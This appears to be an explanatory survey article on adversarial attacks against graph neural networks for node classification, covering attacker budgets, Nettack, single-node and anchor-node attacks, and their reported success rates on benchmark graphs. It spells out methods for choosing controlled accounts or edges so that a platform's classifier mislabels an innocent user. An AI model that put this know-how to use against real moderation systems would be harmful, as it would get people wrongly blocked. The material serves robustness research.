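# Adversarial attacks on graph neural networks that perturb only a few nodes, and how they compare with attacks on the whole graph

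## Graph neural networks and how an attacker's budget is counted

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for graphs, which consist of nodes and the edges that link pairs of them. The nodes might be social network accounts linked by friendships, or scientific papers linked by citations. Each node usually also has features, a list of numbers that describes that node alone, such as which words occur in an account's posts. An adversarial attack is a deliberate, usually small change to the graph that makes the model give wrong answers. Because the model classifies each node partly from its neighbours, an attacker can alter the answer for one node by changing another. With an image classifier, by contrast, the attacker has to alter the image that the model should misclassify.

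Suppose a platform wants to sort its accounts into genuine, spam and automated. Moderators have checked a few by hand, and a model has to label the rest. This task is called node classification, and labels are typically scarce. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labelled nodes per class, about 5% of the nodes in one of their graphs. *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks* (Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues, 2020) describes how a malicious user could join a platform, make friends and post harmless things for a while, then submit one carefully worded post. That post could change the model's output for another account, leading the platform to block an innocent person.

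### One layer, and how far it reaches

Write the features of all N nodes as a matrix X with one row per node, and the edges as an adjacency matrix A, whose entry for nodes u and v is 1 if an edge links them and 0 otherwise. Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN), the model that most attack papers use, computes each layer as

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

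where H⁽⁰⁾ = X. The matrix Ã is A plus the identity, which links every node to itself so that it keeps its own information. D̃ is a diagonal matrix that holds each node's number of links, the self-link included. W⁽ˡ⁾ is a matrix of weights that the model learns and applies to every node alike, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a single node v the same layer reads

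$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}}\; h_u^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\right)$$

Each layer scales the current vectors of node v and its neighbours N(v) using the two degrees d̃, adds them up, and multiplies the sum by the weights.

The scaling affects which accounts an attacker has reason to target. Suppose a victim has three friends, so its d̃ is 4. A friend with no other friends has d̃ = 2 and enters the victim's sum with weight 1/√8, about 0.35. A celebrity with 99 friends enters with weight 1/√400, or 0.05, a seventh as much. However, the celebrity appears in 99 other accounts' sums, while the quiet friend appears in only one. An attacker who wants to change one particular prediction therefore has reason to prefer the quiet account, while one who wants to damage many predictions has some reason to prefer the celebrity. Having many friends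 also protects the victim. If the victim had 99 friends, the quiet account's weight would drop to 0.07.

One layer mixes each node's vector with those of its direct neighbours. In the next layer, those neighbours' vectors already contain information from their own neighbours, so two layers reach two hops and L layers reach L hops. For example, without the nonlinearity σ, the output of a two-layer GCN depends on the node features X through the square of the normalised adjacency matrix, and row v of that square is zero for every node more than two hops from v. The nodes within L hops of v are its receptive field, and the features of any node outside it have no effect on the prediction for v.

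That limit assumes that the weights W and the edges stay fixed. If the platform retrains on a graph that the attacker has changed, the weights change for every node, and distance no longer protects the victim. An attacker who can add edges can also connect a distant account directly to the victim, which puts it one hop away. In a GCN, adding an edge to a node at the boundary of the receptive field has a smaller effect, even if the edge's other end lies outside the field, because it changes the node's degree and therefore the weight of its message.

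### Margin, timing and knowledge

The model's last layer gives each node a score for every class, and the highest score wins. The margin of a node v with true class y is

$$M_v = g(v)_y - \max_{c \neq y} g(v)_c$$

that is, the score of the correct class minus the best score among the wrong ones. Say the model gives a genuine account 0.62 for "genuine", 0.30 for "spam" and 0.08 for "automated". The margin is 0.32. If an attack moves the scores to 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12, the margin is −0.06 and the account is now spam as far as the platform is concerned. The margin at the start thus gives a rough idea of how hard a node will be to flip. An attack that must produce one particular wrong label (a chosen-label attack) asks for more, because that label has to beat all the others. With only two classes the difference disappears.

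An evasion attack changes the graph after training, when the model's weights are fixed, while a poisoning attack changes it before training, so the model learns from the altered graph. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, argued that poisoning is the realistic case for graphs. Node classification models usually train on the same graph they then label, including the test nodes, so changing the graph usually changes the trained model too. Finkelshtein and colleagues chose evasion. A post crafted in March is evasion if the platform trains its model in January and runs it unchanged until June, but it becomes poisoning if the platform retrains every week.

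Attackers also differ in what they know. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual three levels. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, its training data and the labels. A grey-box attacker lacks the parameters but has the training labels, and uses them to train a surrogate model on which to prepare the attack. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the labels and sees only the graph and its features, but may query the model and see its outputs.

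*Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021) points out that the meaning of "black-box" varies a lot from paper to paper. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, use it for an attacker who cannot see even the model's predictions. Such an attacker is much weaker than one who may send the model thousands of queries, so a result against "black-box attacks" means little unless the reader knows which kind of attacker was tested.

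### Attacker nodes and victim nodes

Zügner and colleagues distinguished attacker nodes, which the attacker controls, from victim nodes, whose predictions the attacker wants to change. In their example, a fraudster hijacks some accounts to force a wrong prediction for an account that the fraudster does not control. An attack "on a few nodes" might mean few attacker nodes or few victim nodes. Either number can be small or large, which gives four cases.

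| | Few victim nodes | Many victim nodes |
|---|---|---|
| **Few attacker nodes** | One hijacked account gets one other user blocked | A handful of bots lowers accuracy across the platform |
| **Many attacker nodes** | Hundreds of accounts befriend one user to change that user's label | Edits all over the graph lower accuracy everywhere |

Finkelshtein and colleagues study the simplest version of the top left case, with one attacker node and one victim. Ma and colleagues study the top right, reasoning that real attackers have a few bot accounts but still want to do general damage. Attacks that change edges anywhere in the graph usually belong at the bottom right. An attack can easily belong at the bottom left without seeming to. Attaching fifty new edges to one victim takes a single attacker node if the attacker owns the victim's account. Otherwise it takes fifty accounts, or fewer if some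 of the edges share an owner.

Whether the attacker owns the victim's account is therefore worth stating separately. Zügner and colleagues call an attack direct when the victim is the only attacker node, and an influencer attack when the victim is not among the attacker nodes. A spammer who rewrites their own profile to look genuine makes a direct attack, while someone trying to get another user blocked normally has to use an influencer attack.

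Zhu (2024), in *Multifaceted Anchor Nodes Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, counts both the number of controlled nodes used against each victim and the number used against all victims together. A method that picks a new set of nodes for each victim can have a low first count and a very high second one. Zhu's own attack uses two fixed sets of five nodes by default, so it uses five nodes against any one victim and ten in total, however many victims there are.

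Inconsistent terminology makes this literature harder to follow. Jin and colleagues call an attack on node classification "targeted" if it aims at a small set of victim nodes, while Finkelshtein and colleagues call it targeted if it aims for a particular wrong label. *GAIM* (2024) uses "target nodes" for the nodes that the attacker modifies, whereas most other papers use the term for the nodes whose predictions the attacker wants to change. "Victim" by itself often refers to the model under attack.

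### What a budget can limit

Every attack experiment needs a budget, since an attacker who may rewrite the whole graph can get any result at all. Researchers have limited quite different things:

- The number of attacker nodes. Ma and colleagues require the set S of attacker nodes to have at most r members. *GAIM* allows 1% to 5% of the nodes on small graphs.
- Which nodes qualify. Ma and colleagues also exclude nodes whose degree exceeds a cap m, because bots are rarely celebrities and celebrity accounts are hard to hack.
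- The change to each attacker node's features. *GAIM* allows 2% of them when it varies the node budget. At the other extreme, *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2023) lets the attacker set the features of controlled nodes to anything.
- The number of edges added or removed, either around one victim or over the whole graph.
- The number of new nodes, when the attacker injects nodes instead of altering old ones, along with the edges and features of each. *GANI* (2022) gives an injected node as many non-zero features as an average real node has. It copies the new node's degree from a randomly drawn real node and caps it at twice the average degree.

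Zügner and colleagues put features and edges into a single sum:

$$\sum_u \sum_i |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

Here X′ and A′ describe the graph after the attack, and each changed feature or edge counts as one unit of Δ. A second condition requires every changed feature to belong to an attacker node and every changed edge to have an attacker node on at least one end, which ties the changes to particular accounts. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) uses the sum without this condition, as do Jin and colleagues in their general definition, so the budget does not specify the number of attacker nodes.

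*Let Graph be the Go Board* (2022) varied three of these limits for an injection attack. The number of injected nodes affected the model's performance most, followed by the permitted shift in features and then the number of edges.

### The benchmark graphs, and 5% counted two ways

Nearly all the experiments use a few public graphs. In Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, the features record the words in each paper, and each paper's class is its topic. The Open Graph Benchmark provides ogbn-arxiv, a larger citation graph, and ogbn-products, which links products that customers buy together. The Reddit graph links forum posts on which the same users commented.

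| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,278 | 7 |
| Cora, largest component | 2,485 | 5,069 | 7 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,552 | 6 |
| CiteSeer, largest component | 2,110 | 3,668 | 6 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 3 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 |
| Reddit | about 233,000 | about 11.6 or 57 million, by version | 41 |
| ogbn-products | about 2.4 million | about 62 million | 47 |

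Cora and CiteSeer appear twice because both graphs are disconnected, and attack papers often keep only the largest component. Cora has 78 components, according to *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* (2019). The sizes of both versions come from *Elastic Graph Neural Networks* (2021). Kipf and Welling list 5,429 edges for Cora, probably because some pairs of papers appear twice in the raw list of citations. Ngo and colleagues list 2,708 nodes and 5,069 edges, which matches neither version. Zügner and colleagues use a related graph, Cora-ML, with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. These discrepancies aren't serious in themselves, but they make "5% of Cora" a different number of edges in different papers.

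In the largest component of Cora, which has 2,485 nodes, an edge budget of 5% allows 253 changed edges. Each edge has two ends, so the changes can touch up to 506 nodes, about a fifth of the total. (On all of Cora, the same budget allows 263 changed edges, which can touch up to 526 of 2,708 nodes.) A node budget of 5% would allow 124 attacker nodes in the largest component. A 5% edge budget can therefore spread changes over about four times as many nodes as a 5% node budget.

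An attacker may need anywhere from one to 506 accounts to change those 253 edges, depending on how the edges are arranged and whether both ends must agree to a change. If controlling one end is enough, the attacker needs the smallest set of nodes that includes an end of every changed edge. That is 253 accounts if no two edges share a node, but only one if all of them are new edges from a single node, which would suddenly gain 253 friends. If the platform requires both sides to confirm a friendship and no stranger accepts, adding 253 edges that share no nodes takes 506 accounts.

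Zhu makes this objection. To change an edge in a social network, the attacker must control an account on at least one end, which means buying it or hijacking it. Each extra account costs money and raises the risk of detection, and counting edges measures neither. The objection is strong when the attacker is an outsider, but weaker when the attacker can tamper with the stored graph directly, because changing one edge is then about as easy as changing any other.

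A node budget can also understate an attacker's power unless it comes with a limit on changes per node. One per cent of Cora's nodes is 27 nodes, which have roughly 105 edges in total at Cora's average of 3.9 edges per node. But an attacker who controls those 27 nodes could in principle add or remove an edge between any of them and any other node, which gives more than 72,000 possible pairs to change.

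Attacker nodes also differ in how hard they are to obtain. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) criticises the single-node attack of Finkelshtein and colleagues as unrealistic because changing an existing node takes high authority, and proposes adding a new node instead. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) likewise notes that modification attacks need permission to change existing nodes. The objection is fair when an attacker has to take over one specific account, but it hardly applies to the malicious user in Finkelshtein and colleagues' scenario, who opened the account and can post from it without anyone's permission.

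### Small changes and unnoticed changes

Budgets on features are meant to keep an attack unnoticed. Let η be the vector of changes to one node's features. Its L0 norm is the number of features that change, and its L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change. Both come from work on images, where a tiny change to every pixel is invisible. Finkelshtein and colleagues explain that this doesn't carry over to features made of words. PubMed's features are word frequencies, so an L-infinity limit alone would let the attacker slightly raise the frequency of every word in the vocabulary. The resulting post would use far more distinct words than anyone writes, and a moderator would spot it easily. Finkelshtein and colleagues therefore limit both norms on such data, and keep the number of changed words below the number that an average node contains.

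Every changed word adds the same amount to an L0 count, but even one can stand out. Zügner and colleagues give the example of two words that appear together for the first time in the data. They allow a new word only if it tends to occur with the node's existing words, which they measure with a one-step random walk on a graph of word co-occurrences.

Many datasets store each text's features as an average of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words. An attacker can flip a prediction by changing this average very slightly, but there may be no actual text that produces the changed average. Finkelshtein and colleagues conclude that a realistic attack needs features that can be traced back to words, so they converted their Twitter data to such features.

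For edges, researchers have not only counted changes but also tested whether the attacked graph still resembles the original statistically, for instance in its degree distribution. Jo, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, checked four such tests on Cora. They had a standard edge attack propose four times as many edges as it could use, then used the ones that disturbed each test least. The noticeability scores fell by 64% to 100%, and the attack lost at most 2 percentage points of its effect. The tests were also insensitive to small changes. Scores stayed near zero until the number of changed edges reached 5% to 12% of the graph's total, and none of the four tests reached statistical significance below 10%, which on Cora is more than 500 edges.

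## Testing whether a few controlled nodes can change one chosen prediction

In the narrowest robustness test, an attacker with a small budget tries to change the model's prediction for one victim node. Researchers repeat the test for many victims, starting from the original graph each time, and report how often the attack succeeds. The methods differ mainly in what the attacker may change (words or edges) and in whether the attacker needs to control new nodes for each victim.

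### Nettack

Zügner and colleagues made the first attack of this kind on neural networks for graphs with node features, and called it Nettack. The attacker picks a victim v₀. Among all the graphs that the attacker nodes can produce within the budget Δ, the attacker wants the one that maximises

$$\max_{c\neq y}\;\ln Z^*_{v_0,c}-\ln Z^*_{v_0,y}$$

where y is the victim's correct class and Z* holds the class probabilities from a model trained on the changed graph. Solving this exactly is hopeless, because the attacker would have to train a new model to judge each candidate. Five attacker nodes in Cora-ML have about 14,000 possible edges to the rest of the graph, and there are roughly a hundred million ways to pick two of them.

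Nettack avoids the retraining with a surrogate model, a two-layer GCN without the nonlinearity. Its two weight matrices then merge into a single matrix W, and the scores for all nodes are Â²XW, where Â is the normalised adjacency matrix. The attacker trains this surrogate once on the clean graph and keeps W fixed. For any one node, the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the raw scores, so the attacker can maximise

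$$\mathcal{L}(A,X)=\max_{c\neq y}\,[\hat{A}^2XW]_{v_0c}-[\hat{A}^2XW]_{v_0y}$$

This is the victim's margin with its sign reversed. Once it is positive, the surrogate misclassifies the victim.

The search itself is greedy. At each step, Nettack computes the new value of this expression for every permitted edge flip and every permitted feature flip, makes the best change, and starts again from the new graph until the budget runs out. Each step is cheap. An edge flip changes only a few entries in the victim's row of Â², and a short formula updates each of them in constant time. Features are easier still, because the scores are linear in X. Adding word i to attacker node u changes the gap between a wrong class c and the correct class y by exactly

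$$[\hat{A}^2]_{v_0u}\,(W_{ic}-W_{iy})$$

The left factor is the attacker node's weight in the victim's prediction, and the right factor is how much more the word counts towards c than towards y. So the best words to add are the same for every attacker node, but how much they help depends on the node's weight.

Every edge flip also has to leave the graph's degree distribution nearly unchanged. Zügner and colleagues fitted a power law to the degrees before and after the change and rejected any flip that pushed a likelihood-ratio statistic above 0.004. This threshold is so strict that two samples from the same power law would fail it 95% of the time.

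In each of five random splits, the experiments targeted 40 nodes that the surrogate had classified correctly. Ten had the largest margins, ten had the smallest, and the other twenty were chosen at random. Each attack could make as many changes as the victim's degree plus two, and a new GCN was then trained on the attacked graph. The influencer attack used five random nodes from the victim's neighbourhood as attacker nodes. The datasets were Cora-ML, CiteSeer and PolBlogs, a graph of 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 links and two classes. The table gives the share of victims that the GCN still classified correctly.

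| | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Nettack, direct | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Random new edges at the victim | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Nettack, five influencers | 67% | 62% | 86% |

When an attacker can edit the target node's own features and links, the model almost always misclassifies it. An influencer attack, which controls only five of the target's neighbours, changes about a quarter of the predictions on the citation graphs and far fewer on PolBlogs, where the average blog has 27 links. A random baseline that connects the target to nodes of other classes did more damage than the optimised influencer attack on all three graphs. Access to the target's own edges evidently matters more than choosing the edits well.

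The changed graphs also caused errors in models other than Nettack's surrogate. On Cora-ML, the accuracy of Column Networks, a different architecture for linked data, fell from 84% to 17% under the direct attack and to 68% under the influencer attack. The direct attack still did considerable damage when the attacker could see only the 10% of the graph nearest the victim. The influencer attack required seeing about 75% of the graph, which is probably more than someone controlling five accounts could see.

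### How much one attacker can shift a prediction

Some arithmetic explains why influencer attacks do so much worse on dense graphs. Take a simplified one-layer model that averages the vectors of a node and its neighbours with equal weight, and let s_u be the margin that node u's features would produce alone. A victim with d neighbours then has the margin

$$M_v=\frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}} s_u$$

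Suppose the victim's margin is 0.3 and the attacker controls one of its two neighbours. The attacker's share of the average is 1/3, so the attacker's contribution must fall by 0.9 to bring the margin to zero. With 20 neighbours, the share is 1/21 and the contribution must fall by 6.3, seven times as much.

If the most damaging words each shift the attacker's contribution by 0.1, the attacker must change nine words in the first case and 63 in the second. The average Cora paper contains about 19 words from the dataset's vocabulary, so nine changes might go unnoticed, but 63 would not.

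In a GCN, the attacker's own degree also matters, because neighbours with few links get more weight than those with many. For the victim with 20 neighbours, the contribution of a neighbour with no other links needs to shift by only 1.9, while that of a neighbour with 99 links needs to shift by nearly 14.

### A single attacker node

In the evasion attack of Finkelshtein and colleagues, the attacker has just one node, and not the victim itself. The attacker node a may add a vector of changes η to its own features, and may not touch anyone else's. Starting from η = 0, the attacker repeats the update

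$$\eta_{t+1}=\eta_t+\gamma\,\nabla_{\eta}\,J\big(f(X_a^{\eta_t},v),\,\hat{y}_v\big)$$

where X with the sub- and superscript is the feature matrix after the change, J is the loss on the victim's prediction, ŷ is the label that the model originally gave the victim, and γ is the step size. The gradient runs backwards from the victim's prediction, through the layers and along the edges, to the attacker's features. Each step therefore makes the original label less likely. For a chosen-label attack, the sign changes and the attacker's preferred label takes the place of ŷ.

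How the attacker uses each gradient depends on the type of feature. Cora and CiteSeer record only whether a word is present, so the attacker flips the word with the largest gradient, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the prediction changes or the permitted number of flips is reached. On PubMed and Twitter, whose features are word frequencies, the attacker updates all the frequencies at once and clips each change to the permitted size. It then keeps only the largest changes, up to the permitted number, and sets the rest to zero. The attack runs for at most 20 rounds.

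The attacker could change 1% of the vocabulary on Cora and CiteSeer, or 14 and 37 words respectively. On PubMed, the attacker could change 25 of 500 words, each by at most 0.04. The Twitter limits were much looser. The attacker could change 1,000 of 10,000 words, while the average account used about 520, and could change each frequency by up to 0.01, about eleven times the average non-zero value. Finkelshtein and colleagues meant to keep changes below the dataset averages, but the Twitter limits exceed them, so the attacker in the Twitter experiments is more conspicuous than in the others.

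They tried three ways of choosing the attacker node:

- At random, among the nodes within the victim's reach.
- By gradient. The attacker computes how strongly the victim's loss responds to each node's features and takes the node with the largest single entry. This requires the model or a good copy of it.
- By topology, taking the victim's neighbour with the fewest neighbours. This requires only the graph.

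They also tested attackers who flip one edge instead of changing words. A randomly chosen attacker node may remove one of its links or add one to a node near the victim. To find the best flip, the attacker gives existing edges weight 1 and missing ones weight 0, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to these weights. In a stronger version, the attacker may flip any edge in the graph. The table shows a two-layer GCN's percentage accuracy on the test nodes under attacks that succeed with any wrong label.

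| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.5 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 89.1 |
| One random attacker node | 71.5 | 47.7 | 74.3 | 85.5 |
| Random, at least two hops away | 76.5 | 61.2 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Two random attacker nodes | 67.8 | 42.2 | 69.9 | 84.8 |
| One, chosen by gradient | 64.4 | 37.5 | 68.5 | 53.9 |
| One, chosen by topology | 61.2 | 34.5 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| The victim's own features | 53.4 | 23.4 | 46.3 | 80.1 |
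| One edge of a random attacker node | 70.5 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 82.7 |
| One edge anywhere in the graph | 29.7 | 11.9 | 15.3 | 82.0 |

Each of these accuracies combines the results of many separate attacks. Each of the 1,000 test nodes in a citation graph (249 on Twitter) got its own attack on a fresh copy of the graph. The 71.5% on Cora means that 1,000 attacks, each using one attacker node, turned about 90 correct predictions into wrong ones. It does not mean that one attacker node lowered accuracy on the whole graph by 9 points.

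Picking the right neighbour roughly doubled the drop in accuracy on Cora, from 9 points to 19. On all three citation graphs, the neighbour with the fewest links was a better choice than the node with the largest gradient, even though finding it takes no knowledge of the model. Finkelshtein and colleagues suspect that a gradient measured once, at the start, is a poor guide to where up to 20 rounds of changes will lead. On PubMed, attacking through one well-chosen neighbour left accuracy at 66.0%, about the same as attacking through three random nodes (66.9%), though five random nodes lowered it to 59.7%.

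The damage also depends on the feature values the attacker chooses. When Finkelshtein and colleagues set all of the attacker node's features to zero on PubMed, accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 77.8%.

Twitter is an exception, where attacking through one well-chosen node did far more damage than rewriting the victim's own features. The GCN's weights may explain this. The average account has about 46 links, so when the GCN sums over its neighbourhood, the account's own features have a weight of about 0.02, while those of a neighbour with no other links have a weight of about 0.10. However, the results for chosen attackers are noisy, with standard deviations of 10 to 11 points over five runs.

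Changing one edge anywhere in the graph did by far the most damage to the GCN on the citation graphs. The averaging example helps explain why. If the victim with two neighbours and a margin of 0.3 gains a new neighbour with contribution s, its margin becomes (0.9 + s)/4, which is negative once s falls below −0.9. The 0.9 is the same as before, but the attacker no longer has to produce it by changing a few words and can instead search the whole graph for an existing node that clearly belongs to another class.

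This attacker is also much less realistic. The best edge differs from victim to victim, and it may belong to the victim or link two accounts the attacker has never had access to. The attack's effect depends on the architecture too. On Cora, the same attack cut a GCN's accuracy to 29.7%, but it cut the accuracy of a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, only from 78.2% to 67.8%. For edges of a random attacker node, Finkelshtein and colleagues report two different accuracies on PubMed, 59.7% and 65.1%, so small differences in that row are weak evidence.

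They also compared their edge attacks with Nettack, giving accuracies of 67% on Cora and 62% on CiteSeer for its influencer attack. Those figures match the ones Zügner and colleagues published for a different experiment, which retrained the GCN after the attack and targeted 40 selected nodes per split. Accuracy in that experiment started at 90% and 88%, so Nettack's five influencers lowered it by 23 and 26 points, compared with 10 and 20 points for changing one edge of a random attacker node. Neither the accuracies nor the drops show which attack is stronger, because the set-ups differ so much.

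Some models built to resist attacks did no better than the ordinary GCN. Soft Medoid GCN replaces the usual weighted sum with an average that gives less weight to outlying neighbours, but one random attacker node cut its accuracy on Cora from 78.8% to 48.8%, a much larger fall than for the ordinary GCN. Training a model on attacked examples also barely helped, and on PubMed the adversarially trained GCN scored slightly lower under attack (73.5%) than the ordinary one (74.3%).

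### Can one node force any label?

Finkelshtein and colleagues state in their abstract that an attacker can force the model to give any target node a chosen label by slightly changing one arbitrary other node. Their own chosen-label tests on the GCN support a much weaker claim:

| Success rate for a chosen label | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random attacker node | 9.1% | 21.6% | 12.7% |
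| One, chosen by topology | 17.0% | 30.9% | 17.2% |
| One edge anywhere in the graph | 59.4% | 78.7% | 80.1% |

A random attacker node fails about four times in five on CiteSeer and nine times in ten on Cora, and even the remaining successes probably overstate the attack's effect. On PubMed, a random attacker node lowered accuracy by only 4.2 points when any wrong label counted as a success, so most of the 12.7% of nodes that ended up with the attacker's chosen label were probably misclassified already, many of them with that label. Only an attacker who may flip any edge in the graph, and so isn't confined to one arbitrary node, comes close to choosing labels at will.

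### Reusing the same few nodes on every victim

All the attacks described so far start from scratch for each victim, and may need a new account each time. In *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks*, Zang, Xie and colleagues (2020) looked for a small, fixed set of "anchor" nodes that works against every victim. The attacker flips the link between the victim and each anchor, removing it if it exists and adding it if it doesn't, and changes nothing else in the graph.

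To find the anchors, Zang and colleagues give every node a number between 0 and 1 that says how strongly it acts as an anchor, starting from 0. They then go through the labelled training nodes one at a time:

1. If the current anchors already change the node's prediction, they move on.
2. Otherwise, they estimate the smallest change to the numbers that would push the node across its nearest decision boundary, and add it.
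3. They rescale the numbers to a fixed overall length, which keeps the set small, and clip them to between 0 and 1.

After each pass, nodes with a value above 0.5 become anchors and the rest drop out. The search ends when the anchors change the predictions of 90% of the training nodes, or after 100 passes. On Cora, the search needs only 140 labelled nodes, and the anchors also work on the 1,000 test nodes.

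With 7.9 anchors on average, the attack changed 84.2% of the GCN's predictions on Cora. In one of the ten runs, six anchors changed 80.5%. A similar number of randomly chosen anchors changed only 22%. On CiteSeer, the attack changed 77.1% of predictions with 7.7 anchors, but on PolBlogs it changed only 43.1% with 26.6, because the many existing links dilute the new ones. The Cora anchors also worked on models that weren't used to find them, changing 85.2% of a graph attention network's predictions.

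The anchors nearly always belong to a single class, and the attack makes the model assign victims to that class. On Cora, 99.9% of the successfully attacked nodes were assigned to the anchors' class. The attack changed 96.5% of the predictions for nodes from other classes, but none for nodes from the anchors' class. A spammer could therefore use a set of spam anchors to have almost anyone labelled as spam, but not to get a spam account cleared.

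Zang and colleagues compared this with the fast gradient attack (FGA), which follows the gradient to pick new edges for every victim. With the same number of flipped links per victim, FGA changed 89.7% of the predictions on Cora, but it used 1,406 different anchor nodes, more than half the graph. An attacker who has to buy or hijack accounts would clearly do better to change 84% of the predictions with eight accounts.

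However, the anchors attack one victim at a time, and the published rate applies when the other victims' links are intact. Using eight anchors on all 2,708 nodes at once would flip more than 21,000 links in a graph with 5,278 edges. Each anchor would then be linked to nearly every node, which would sharply reduce its weight in a GCN. For a victim with 12 links, an anchor with five links has a weight of about 0.11, while an anchor with 2,700 has a weight of about 0.005. The 84% rate is therefore not evidence that eight anchors could wreck the whole classifier at once.

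Zhu tried to close the gap to FGA by training several anchor sets together with a second GCN that picks the most suitable set for each victim. Training starts with fractional anchor numbers, as in the original method. A growing penalty then enforces the limit on the size of each set, and "annealing" gradually pushes every number towards 0 or 1, so that rounding at the end has little effect. The comparison below gives the share of predictions changed when an attack may control five nodes per victim. It includes *GUAP* (2023), which adds a few new nodes to the graph as anchors. Wiki is a graph of 2,405 web pages and their hyperlinks.

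| | Cora | CiteSeer | Wiki | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA, new nodes for each victim | 95.0% | 96.3% | 86.7% | not finished in 72 hours |
| Zhu, two fixed sets of five | 93.8% | 92.4% | 92.6% | 59.5% |
| Zang and colleagues, one fixed set | 77.4% | 76.6% | 85.6% | 50.0% |
| *GUAP*, one set of new nodes | 75.3% | 75.2% | 85.4% | 55.0% |

Ten controlled nodes came within four points of FGA on Cora and CiteSeer and beat it on Wiki. In a separate test on Cora, one set changed 81.4% of the predictions, two sets 94.7% and three sets 95.2%. The second set probably helps because anchors cannot change the predictions for nodes of their own class, while a set from another class can. When Zhu picked a set at random for each victim, the success rate on Cora fell from 93.8% to 78.3%.

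Attacks through a few controlled nodes also worked less well on dense graphs. On a Facebook graph with about 44 links per account, controlling ten nodes per victim changed only 27% of the predictions with Zhu's method and 38% with FGA.

### Choosing new neighbours by their position

An attacker who adds edges at the victim has thousands of possible new neighbours to consider. *GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) narrows the search by looking at each candidate's position in graphlets, which are small connected patterns of two to five nodes. Each distinct position in a graphlet is called an orbit, and the 30 graphlets have 73 orbits in total. GOttack favours orbit 15, which is either end of a chain of five nodes, and orbit 18, which is the tip of the long arm in a pattern where one node has two arms of one step and one arm of two steps.

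Both positions are far from the dense parts of the graph. Alom and colleagues argue that a random walk takes longest to reach such nodes, so connecting the victim to them opens paths to remote parts of the graph. A simpler reason may be that the GCN gives nodes at the end of a branch a large weight in a new neighbour's sum, because they have few links.

They also found that other attacks tend to pick the same nodes, even though those attacks don't use orbit information. On Cora, these nodes make up 24% of the graph but received 60% of FGA's first edges. On PolBlogs, they make up 9% of the graph but received 37.5% of the first edges. CiteSeer did not show this preference, as these nodes make up 22% of the graph and received 20% of the first edges.

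GOttack is a poisoning attack. The table shows the misclassification rate among the victims on Cora.

| Changed edges per victim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN: GOttack | 41% | 54% | 62% | 66% | 71% |
| GCN: Nettack | 34% | 50% | 58% | 66% | 70% |
| GraphSAGE: GOttack | 59% | 78% | 86% | 88% | 92% |
| GraphSAGE: Nettack | 58% | 66% | 70% | 74% | 77% |

Against a GCN, GOttack's advantage over Nettack is at most seven points and disappears as the budget grows. PRBCD, a gradient method built for large graphs, reached 76% with five edges and had the best result in 10 of the 25 GCN comparisons, compared with 8 for GOttack. GOttack did much better against GraphSAGE, which combines a node's own vector with a summary of a sample of its neighbours, and came first in 13 of 20 comparisons. Ngo and colleagues tested GOttack and Nettack again in 2026. A node's position in the graph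 is at least an easy guide to good endpoints, since an attacker can work it out without the model.

### The smallest budget that flips each victim

With a fixed budget, five edges may be too few for one victim and four too many for another. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, turned the problem around. Their method, MiBTack, looks for the smallest number of edge flips at the victim that makes the model misclassify it:

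$$\min_{\delta_v}\;\|\delta_v\|_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad M_v(\delta_v)<0$$

The vector δ_v has one entry for each other node, equal to 1 if the attacker flips the victim's link to that node and 0 otherwise. M_v is the margin defined earlier, computed after the flips.

MiBTack treats edge flips as fractions between 0 and 1 during the search. At each step, it follows the gradient to lower the margin, keeping only as many flips as the current budget allows, then rounds the remaining fractions up to whole flips and checks the prediction. If the model now misclassifies the victim, the budget shrinks; otherwise it grows. Either way, it changes by 10% or one edge, whichever is more. The search crosses the decision boundary repeatedly in smaller steps and keeps the successful attack with the fewest flips.

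An attack that targets the most probable wrong class from the start may use more edges than it needs, because that class is not necessarily the easiest to reach. For one Cora node, the GCN gave the correct class a probability of 0.857, the most probable wrong class 0.055 and another wrong class 0.036. To choose its first target, MiBTack tries one edge flip towards each wrong class and picks the class that gains most.

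Zhang and colleagues attacked 250 random test nodes in each graph, and the GCN misclassified every one of them afterwards.

| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge flips for all 250 victims | 330 | 444 | 348 | 1,961 |
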